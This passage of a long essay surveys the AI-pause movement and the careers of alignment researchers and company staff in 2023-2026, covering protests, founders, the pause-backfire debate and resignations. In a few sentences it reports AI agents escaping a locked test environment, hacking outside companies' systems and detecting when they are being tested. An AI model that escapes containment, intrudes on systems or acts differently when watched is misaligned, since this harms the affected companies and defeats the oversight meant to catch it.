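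Elmore cares more about stopping the advance of AI than about which policy stops it. She would not, however, promote a law that merely made training data unaffordable, because it would hide the reason for stopping. She also doesn't think campaigners have to give companies a list of conditions for starting again. In her view, companies must give the public a reasonable guarantee of safety, and humanity could spend a century looking for one. A PauseAI supporter may therefore want something very close to a permanent ban.

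Stop AI, a smaller group that formed in San Francisco in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, whereas PauseAI keeps its protests legal. ControlAI seeks a ban on superintelligence, mostly by lobbying legislators directly. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign.

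### Volunteers, paid staff and crowds

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI alone. He put his job on hold in May 2023 and, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, held the first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, drew two people, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart. A year after its founding, PauseAI could coordinate protests in thirteen countries, and in June 2025 it held what was then its largest protest, again at Google DeepMind.

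Most of this work was unpaid. In 2024 PauseAI described itself as consisting "almost exclusively of volunteers", and its Discord chat server had more than 1,500 members. By March 2026 it had a paid executive team, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive and directors for organising and communications. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 16 national PauseAI chapters, plus six local groups within PauseAI US.

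Support jumped in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a few years. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

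Far fewer people turned up in person. On 21 November PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds, while Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) put it at about 1,000. Even if the higher figure is right and only 20,000 people had signed up in September, turnout equalled 5 percent of sign-ups. A crowd of 1,000 would still be 500 times the size of the first British protest.

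Other movements also began to organise protests. Two weeks after PauseAI's march, hundreds of people walked through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills reports that the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull the Plug organised the march, and that the marchers objected to new data centres as well as to uncontrolled AI.

In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded a nonprofit called Irreplaceable in August, and on 20 October it organised a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Some of their signs were about water use and the power of technology companies. Irreplaceable's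 *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, of which at least three (Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race) exist mainly because of AI risk. The others include the Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group.

The older campaigns had sought such allies. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside teachers, actors and Christian leaders. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown, relies on YouTube creators with a combined 300 million subscribers, and the Center for AI Safety takes the signatures to lawmakers. A nurse who joins a walkout over jobs adds to the number of people demanding a freeze, but she has not moved into AI safety or left alignment research. Crowd sizes from late 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how the AI safety field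 changed.

### Where the founders and staff came from

The careers of the people in charge are more informative. The table lists ten founders and senior figures.

| | Role in campaigning | Earlier work | Alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Cosmology, then machine learning at MIT | Yes, including interpretability |
| Joep Meindertsma | Founded PauseAI | Database engineering, running a software firm | No |
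| Maxime Fournes | Chief executive of PauseAI | Machine learning engineering in industry | No |
| Otto Barten | Board member of PauseAI | Sustainable energy engineering, then raising awareness of extinction risks | No |
| Holly Elmore | Runs PauseAI US | Doctorate in biology, research on wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities | No |
| Joseph Miller | Directs PauseAI UK | Interpretability research on language models | Yes |
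| Guido Reichstadter | Led a PauseAI team, co-founded Stop AI | Jewellery business, protests for abortion rights | No |
| Andrea Miotti | Founded ControlAI | Policy work at Conjecture | No |
| Vael Gates | Founded Humans in Control | Outreach to AI researchers | No |
| David Krueger | Founded Evitable | University research on alignment | Yes |

Only three of the ten had done technical alignment research, and at least two of them continued it. Tegmark's group at MIT kept studying the insides of neural networks while his institute campaigned. Miller published work on a single neuron in GPT-2 in early 2023, joined Stewart's protest that year, and published another paper in 2024 on methods for finding circuits in language models. By then he also led PauseAI's data science team, which surveyed people about their views on AI risk and what might convince them. A headcount that gave each person one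 job would include him in only one of his two fields.

Meindertsma, by contrast, was a database engineer who had spent several years reading about AI safety before he founded PauseAI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He had also co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in political decisions. Neither he nor Fournes had done alignment research, but because both have technical backgrounds, a careless survey could record them as people who left technical work for advocacy.

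Gates is harder to classify because Gates's 2023 work was already a kind of advocacy, aimed at experts. *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety* (Gates, 2023) collected reading material for persuading researchers to take the risks seriously. Gates turned to ordinary voters in January 2026, founding Humans in Control to organise them, and handed the organisation over to Jon Warnow in August.

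Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, and these ten are the most visible. Campaigns have good reason to put forward anyone with research credentials, so the share of alignment researchers among ordinary staff and volunteers is probably lower than three in ten. Laiba Rehman, profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026, may be more typical. She put her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold because she believed AI could cause extinction within two years, and she now volunteers for PauseAI and writes about AI safety.

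The campaigns were also too small to have drawn a large share of technical researchers. Even if all 30 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count of PauseAI and ControlAI had been alignment researchers in 2022, they would have been only a tenth of the technical researchers he counted that year. The careers above suggest that the real number was a few people. Volunteering is harder to measure, since an alignment researcher who protests at weekends has not changed jobs.

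For comparison, MIRI's technical governance team published the careers of four members, three of whom had come from alignment research. Such people can use what they know about AI training to draft a treaty on it, but not to hand out leaflets, so a researcher who has lost hope in alignment has little professional reason to prefer leafleting. Some have joined protests anyway. Michaël Trazzi, who co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2018 before turning to podcasts and film, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, while Reichstadter did the same outside Anthropic's in San Francisco.

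### The reasons they gave

Many campaigners fear that safety work will not be finished in time, but few put it as strongly as Yudkowsky. Elmore's basic case for a pause is that people are building something they can't control and need time to learn how to control it. She adds that they may discover it can never be safe. Her position is compatible with considerable hope for alignment research, given enough time. Miller told Foot that a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause, but that people could get things under control with one.

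This complicates the first of the three explanations for the shift, alignment pessimism. Rehman and Meindertsma had not worked on alignment; they became alarmed about AI and went straight into campaigning. Pessimism can therefore increase the share of advocates in the field by drawing in newcomers, even if no alignment researchers give up, and a campaigner who says that alignment is running late may never have worked on it.

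Another reason to join, which even an optimist about alignment could accept, is the claim that advocacy is neglected. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that the chance to slow AI will probably be brief, that too few people are acting on it, and that grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety. Gates founded one of the groups that would benefit, and most of the groups wrote their own entries in the post. But Wiblin (2026) makes a similar point in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, where he is not raising money for a campaign group. He observes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet very important to them. If so, a campaign has to make people care enough for politicians to fear them, but it needn't change anyone's mind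 about AI.

Elmore also thinks the field misjudged the public. She says the Future of Life Institute would never have published its 2023 letter if it had listened to the AI safety community, yet polls soon afterwards found that most Americans agreed with much of the letter. Her evidence was new in 2023, which helps to explain why campaigns started then. This also fits Meindertsma's timing, since he had been reading about the danger for years but founded PauseAI two months after the letter.

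Some people may have joined because campaigning suited their skills, though this is easier to infer from their careers than to find in their statements. Elmore comes closest to saying it when she says that advocates, unlike safety researchers, can "just say what we want" without having to work out the exact policy. That makes the work open to people with no training in machine learning or law. Reichstadter already knew how to stage a protest, and the founders of Irreplaceable had run campaigns on other subjects. Someone with that experience and no mathematics would be more useful as a campaigner than as a researcher, whatever the prospects of alignment. But suitability explains only why a worried person chose campaigning over research, not why so many started in the same few years.

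### Would a pause backfire?

Some alignment researchers stayed away because they thought a pause would make things worse. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, made this case most fully in an online debate in September 2023. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that a worldwide pause that achieves its aims is unlikely ever to happen, and that if it did, the global government needed to enforce it would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

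Nora Belrose believed that a pause in only some countries would push research to the others. The wiki entry *Nora Belrose* quotes her prediction that illegal laboratories would also appear in the countries that had paused, and would train models on hardware abroad to avoid detection. She expected these laboratories to care less about safety than existing ones do.

She also expected alignment research to stall during a pause. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and she thought their theories from that period had contributed little. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* warns of another "winter", in which false ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them. Her main examples were MIRI's failed research and Russell's work on machines that learn what people want. One reader replied that MIRI's failure was weak evidence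 for the newer methods, because if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, its approach would probably have failed anyway, and so might everyone else's. Her objection also applies less to a pause like PauseAI's, which would let safety research continue.

Another contributor to the debate accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. He said hardly anyone wanted a brief pause in a few countries for its own sake. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws while they negotiated a lasting international agreement. Belrose answered that he couldn't assume the agreement would follow, and that without it the world would be left with the partial pause she had criticised, or with none.

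They also disagreed about precedents. A third participant offered to bet that nobody could name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. The examples given in reply were the ban on CFCs, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the United Nations declaration against human cloning. Neither is a close match for giving up frontier AI. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, and human cloning was never a large business, but a country that gives up frontier AI has no substitute.

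The argument about tyranny depends heavily on estimates. In the discussion under her post, Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent, and the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if efforts to enforce a pause succeeded. On those estimates, an enforced pause is much worse than no pause, because it creates a danger at least fifteen times as large as the one it removes. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 60 percent, thinks a pause would eliminate that risk, and considers tyranny as bad as extinction would find the same pause worthwhile even if Belrose is right about tyranny.

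Campaigners also reject Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny. They point out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world dictatorship, and that an inspection treaty falls far short of a world government. Her estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty, but she doubted that one would be enough. The nuclear comparison is fair for large data centres, but better algorithms would weaken it, because inspectors would then have to watch many more people.

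#### Progress stored up during a pause

A more common objection is that AI would leap forward when a pause ended. Westover conceded this for a pause that lets chip production continue. Algorithms and data could also accumulate during a pause, and people call this combined stock of chips, algorithms and data an overhang. Researchers would have less time to notice problems at each stage of the leap.

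Elmore accepts part of this objection. She says a pause should begin soon, well before anyone is close to a dangerous model, because otherwise a small improvement in algorithms might let somebody build one with existing chips. But she thinks the objection is overblown, because it assumes that everyone would keep working at the same rate during a pause. She argues that manufacturers would make fewer advanced chips, since data centres are the main buyers. Engineers would also take other jobs, and AI companies would lose investors.

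Her argument about engineers and investors is plausible for a long pause. Her argument about chips is weaker. A ban on training new models would still let companies run existing ones, and running them for hundreds of millions of users takes enormous numbers of chips. PauseAI's standard demand exempts general hardware work, so those chips could keep improving. Elmore is open to hardware restrictions, and a pause that included them would largely avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to win because it would set the campaign against chip manufacturers as well as AI companies.

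An overhang does harm only if the pause ends before researchers know how to safely use the progress that built up during it. Campaigners who want development frozen until somebody proves it safe would say that a pause that ends early has failed. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't answer Belrose, who expected pauses to end too early.

#### Karnofsky's doubts about weak pauses

Karnofsky's views were much closer to the campaigners'. In 2023 he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately, and that a series of pauses might reasonably last for decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if companies built AI that powerful soon. But he didn't campaign for a pause, because he feared that doing so would lead to a bad one.

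He worried that governments might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more chips, then lift the ban after a few years. Progress could then be extraordinarily fast, and the public might feel that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. He also worried that a law companies could easily evade might drive the most cautious people out of AI development and leave the rest to race ahead.

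He thought, for example, that an American law against training models larger than the current ones would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and officials enforced it unevenly. He held both opinions with little confidence. They differed mainly because he cared whether a pause was likely to last and grow stronger, which depends on the public support that the campaigns try to build.

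Karnofsky preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. He hoped people who disagreed about the size of the risk could agree on such conditions, and he said regulation would have to go further. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That interest is a reason for caution about his preference for company policies, though his support for a global pause went against it.

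One commenter told him that he was too focused on regulation, arguing that if the public came to see building superintelligence as shameful, investors, suppliers and employees might abandon the industry, and companies would have no law to exploit. Others doubted that public disapproval could slow such powerful companies, or that voters would accept the job losses from a pause that included hardware. Another reply compared AI to nuclear power, which public fear held back for decades in a way that was hard to reverse. That would appeal to people who want a permanent ban, but for those who want to wait only until alignment is ready, the pause might never end.

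Karnofsky thought that at least somebody should try pause advocacy, partly to learn whether the public would respond. The September sign-ups suggest that people will respond, at least after a shock, but the turnout at the marches suggests that most of them do little more than sign up.

#### A refusal to join

*Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, a post by a researcher with a doctorate who used ChatGPT every day, accepts that a powerful misaligned AI could threaten humanity but argues that such an AI was nowhere near. The researcher had tried to turn language models into agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, and they kept failing. He expected them to keep failing however large the models became. As a test, he proposed asking a model to find and install a 3D graphics program, learn to use it and make a sphere. He was fairly sure no future GPT would manage this.

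He thought an early pause would delay the benefits of AI and leave researchers trying to make systems safe without having seen anything like them. He noted that someone doing alignment research in the 1990s would not have studied language models. His critics answered that such a busy field might quickly produce another design without the limits of language models. They also said that governments would need years to set up data centre monitoring, so waiting for clear danger would mean starting too late.

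His forecast has failed. By September 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies' computer systems, and Foot lists reports of these break-ins among the reasons people rushed to join PauseAI UK. The post did allow for that possibility. It said that if AI approached dangerous capabilities before safety research was ready, "we should probably stop or pause", and its author had named the ability to act independently as the most dangerous capability.

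## Who left the AI companies, and who stayed

Most of the people whose departures from AI companies made news between 2024 and late 2026 either took other technical jobs or had never worked on alignment. If many alignment researchers had left frontier companies for policy or campaigning, that would be strong evidence that pessimism about alignment drove the shift. These researchers see the newest models before almost anyone else, so they should be among the first to know if their work is failing.

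### Thirteen departures

| | Left | Earlier work | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | 2024 | Led alignment research at OpenAI | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2024 | Chief scientist of OpenAI, led its alignment team with Leike | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 (dismissed) | Alignment research at OpenAI | Investment fund |
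| Steven Adler | 2024 | Safety research and dangerous-capability tests at OpenAI | Writing on AI policy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Governance research at OpenAI | AI forecasts and policy proposals |
| Miles Brundage | 2024 | Policy research at OpenAI | Founded an institute that promotes independent audits |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Hoped to study poetry |
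| Noam Shazeer and John Jumper | June 2026 | Gemini and AlphaFold at Google | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Bilal Chughtai | Summer 2026 | Safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind | BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit |
| Josh Engels | 2026 | AGI safety team at Google DeepMind | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Research on training models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Unclear |
| Robert O'Callahan | September 2026 | AI chips at Google | Unclear |

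Seven of the thirteen had done technical safety work: Leike, Sutskever, Aschenbrenner, Adler, Sharma, Chughtai and Engels. Leike continued that work at a rival company, and Sutskever started a company to build a safe superintelligence. Adler is the only one of the seven who clearly turned to policy. Chughtai's new employer does neither alignment research nor campaigning; it teaches AI safety to people from many professions, some of whom will go on to one or the other.

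Kokotajlo and Brundage are probably the best-known people to leave a frontier company for public work on AI policy, and both had already worked on governance or policy at OpenAI. Brundage is also the only one of the thirteen who went into independent auditing. Technical researchers can move into auditing more easily than into lobbying. Beth Barnes, for example, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI before she founded the model-testing group METR. But she left OpenAI before ChatGPT came out, and government institutes have since hired some of the people who might have followed her.

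A list of thirteen prominent people can't show the rate at which researchers left. Newspapers cover researchers who resign with a warning and ignore those who move quietly from an alignment team to a think tank, or to a product team at the same company. The list probably overstates the share who left in alarm, because several of them made the news for that reason.

### From the February resignations to the July letter

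*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at the leading companies had publicly quit within days of each other. Sharma's resignation letter described a world in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week because she objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither argued that alignment research had failed.

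Other employees protested without leaving. After the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute was about who may use AI and for what, and it would arise even if alignment were solved.

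Ordinary competition for staff also continued. In June, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, and Jumper, who worked on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, were leaving for rival companies within a week of each other.

By then the companies themselves had begun to talk about slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic became the first to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside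 companies.

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement mentioned earlier that Jack Clark of Anthropic reported on. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

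Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the employees' request as one for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to pause. The request was hardly a revolt, since the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the aim and placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

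Most of the signatories cannot have been alignment researchers. In 2025, McAleese counted a total of 85 full-time safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if all of them had signed, they would have made up about 6 percent of the 1,324 signatories. His count was narrow, but three times as many would still be less than a fifth. The statement is therefore better evidence that people who build AI are worried than that alignment researchers have despaired.

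Several leaders of alignment work did sign, including Leike, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, Google's Anca Dragan and Meta's Summer Yue. They asked for government action and went back to their technical jobs, so a headcount by occupation does not capture this kind of political activity. Some of the signatories' personal comments explain why they did both. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that slowing down would give people much-needed time, but that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

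### Coxon and the September resignations

Coxon's resignation in early September drew far more attention than any departure before it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He therefore left capabilities research rather than alignment research.

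His complaint was mainly about the companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win because no rival would act as responsibly. In an interview with Madison Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also had a technical concern, that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

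The post received more than 115 million views within about two days. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) points out that researchers had been quitting with similar warnings for years and that hardly anyone outside the field had noticed. Lambert, who writes about language models and considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks the incidents and scientific breakthroughs of 2026 had made the public more willing to listen. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the post, but doubts that anyone expected it to reach so many people.

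Coxon's effect came from this audience. Linch estimated in 2022 that one AI developer's work brings advanced AI forward by about 18 minutes a year, so losing one developer hardly delays it. A resignation that brings tens of thousands of sign-ups to PauseAI UK might do more. But the next person to resign may not get the same result, because much of the attention came from surprise.

Two safety researchers from Google DeepMind followed within a week. Engels, who had worked on its AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026). Chughtai said time could be running out (Reuters, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, 2026) and worried that AI was advancing faster than alignment research (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*,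 2026).

Chughtai's career is the closest in the September group to what the alignment-pessimism explanation predicts, but it isn't an exact match. He said he was still optimistic that AI could be developed safely and that his next job would focus on this, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人*, 2026). He seems to have concluded that alignment was behind schedule and that more people should work on safety, which could lead someone to teaching as naturally as to campaigning.

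O'Callahan left Google later in the month. His team was designing chips to make AI faster and much cheaper to run, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) quotes him as saying that he did not consider disaster certain, but that the uncertainty was alarming enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future irresponsible. He also said that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the effects of his work. Like Coxon, he had helped to build AI and wanted to stop. People like them may well become advocates, but they would come from the AI industry at large rather than from alignment research.

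### Pressure on company policy

Researchers who stayed at the companies had some power over their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this power to how few people can advance the most capable models. In 2025, companies offered the most sought-after of these people pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many researchers can also criticise company strategy openly on social media. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

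Curi lists several things this pressure may have achieved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

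It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI said that it welcomed internal debate but based its policy positions on how fast its technology was advancing. Executives were also facing a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable, which gave them a reason to support bills they could influence. Employees who take credit for a policy change and a company that denies being pushed both have an interest in their own version of events. The dropped donation is the most convincing case because researchers had publicly objected to that particular group, but the timing doesn't prove that their objections caused the decision.

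On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi presents the dismissals as a signal about dissent, whereas OpenAI described them as a response to a breach of trust. The researchers' influence caused friction in Washington, where some officials complained that companies opposed a proposal one month and supported it the next. One person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI's influence on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

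Being able to threaten to resign gives someone who wants regulation a reason to keep a technical job at an AI company. An interpretability researcher who joins a think tank gains time to write about policy but can no longer make that threat. However, the most powerful threats come from people the company needs for its next model, many of whom work on capabilities. A company that lost its alignment team would be embarrassed and might lose more staff, but it could still train the model.

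### Alarmed researchers who stayed

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers can push models towards better behaviour but still cannot reliably align them.

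Alarm was not enough to drive Hubinger and Marks out of technical work. Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, yet the July statement shows that many senior people were still in place. Seniority also brings more influence and more shares, and either could keep a worried person at work.

Hubinger gave 10 percent as a minimum, but even a 20 percent risk would mean he expects humanity to survive the decade. By contrast, the five MIRI researchers who gave estimates had all thought failure more likely than not. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's 10 percent within ten years is more alarming than the same figure in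 the survey. Still, his estimate is closer to the typical respondent's than to Yudkowsky's.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he wrote as evhub (2025), he called most existing language models pretty well aligned. He thought he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would. He was worried about later systems. He first wrote the essay for colleagues at Anthropic, and he thanked Leike, Marks and Olah, among others, for discussing it with him. Evidently, alignment researchers at the company could say that the problem was unsolved without leaving.

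The cases of Hubinger and Marks therefore limit how much alignment pessimism can explain, but they don't refute it as an explanation. In the earlier model of *S* and *T*, a researcher has a strong reason to leave only if they are confident that alignment will take far too long. MIRI's leaders had that confidence, but Hubinger's writing suggests that he does not. Someone who thinks the problem is hard, unsolved and perhaps tractable should usually continue.

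People who stay also have arguments that don't depend on how hard alignment is. One is that a safety researcher inside a company can study unreleased models and see risks that outsiders learn about months later. Another is that the race will continue anyway, so the world is better off if careful people are near the front of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique of the company, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic has one of the few fully worked-out plans, that its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

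The same critique describes that plan as a gamble. According to CA23, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then stop and spend its lead on alignment research before going further. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Even if AI assistants made research ten times as productive, the upper end of what Larsen and colleagues imagined, a month would equal only ten months of ordinary work. That might be enough for someone who thinks alignment is nearly done, but it would make almost no difference for the pessimist in the earlier illustration, who expects it to take 20 years.

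Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, makes a similar point from a more sympathetic position. He writes that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and much less so to someone who thinks they are well beyond those methods. How hard the problems are also seems to be the main disagreement between the safety researchers who work there and the pessimists who wish they didn't.

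Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains that after nearly seven years at the foundation, where he led research on the potential impact of advanced AI, he was going to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. A study that counted only departures from frontier companies would miss moves like his and so overstate how much talent the companies were losing.

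Some reasons for staying are less flattering. Alignment jobs at frontier companies pay well, and in September reports suggested that Anthropic might go public at a value approaching $2 trillion. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Lambert thinks the companies' staff, especially Anthropic's, have lost touch with how the rest of the world sees AI, which could make them overestimate both the danger and the importance of working there. Experts' decisions to stay are therefore a poor guide to whether they should, though none of this proves that staying is wrong.

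### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked employees of the frontier companies to leave. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He says he doesn't judge people who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of shipping the next model.

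Bengio also rejects the companies' reasons for racing. American companies say China must not be the first to build AI that improves itself, and each says it is the only one that would use such AI responsibly. Bengio replies that no country or company is ready to build it safely. He notes that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just given speeches much like his own to the UN Security Council, and he accuses them of doing too little about a danger they often describe.

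Bengio doubts that governments will regulate AI adequately in time, and he invites researchers to join LawZero rather than go into policy. He founded the nonprofit in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and does not scheme against its users. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He says he has never been more confident that there is a path to AI that stays under human control. MIRI's leaders share his distrust of the AI race, but they turned to politics because they had even less hope for research.

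The earlier model shows why distrust of companies and pessimism about alignment are separate. Suppose a researcher's work at a company would take *a* days off the time alignment needs, *S*, but also take *b* days off the time until dangerous AI arrives, *T*, because safer products sell better. At a nonprofit the figures would be *a*′ and *b*′. The chance of success depends only on the gap between *S* and *T*, so the researcher should stay if

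*a* − *b* > *a*′ − *b*′.

If the company job shortens *S* by 10 days and *T* by 4, while the nonprofit job shortens *S* by 5 and leaves *T* unchanged, staying is slightly better, by 6 days to 5. If the company job shortens *T* by 6 days instead, leaving is better, by 5 days to 4. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds whether alignment needs 6 years or 60, because it depends on how much access helps and how much safety work speeds up the race. Pessimism matters indirectly, because someone who thinks existing methods are useless would set *a* near zero, and any speedup would then count against staying.

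If Hubinger accepted Bengio's invitation, he would still do technical alignment work, but at a nonprofit instead of a company, and the share of the field working on governance would not change. Newspapers would probably still report that he, like Coxon, had quit over safety.

Bengio's appeal is weakest on what happens if LawZero succeeds. A safe design helps only if the companies adopt it or LawZero can compete with them, and he doesn't expect enough regulation to force the companies to adopt it. He says that LawZero is running its own race and plans to raise billions more. Anthropic's founders also left a company because its approach to safety worried them, and they ended up in the race that Bengio now wants their employees to leave. LawZero has no shareholders, so it avoids one of the pressures Bengio sees on the companies' chief executives, but it will still have to satisfy the funders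 who provide the billions it needs.

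## Political openings from 2023 to 2026

Bengio doubted that governments would regulate AI in time, although they had been working on it for three years. In 2023 Britain and the United States both set up offices to test advanced AI, and some alignment researchers went to work in them. The two governments have since treated those offices very differently, which helps show how closely people's careers followed politics.

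### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that mostly run independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and argue about their cost and feasibility. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and the public mood.

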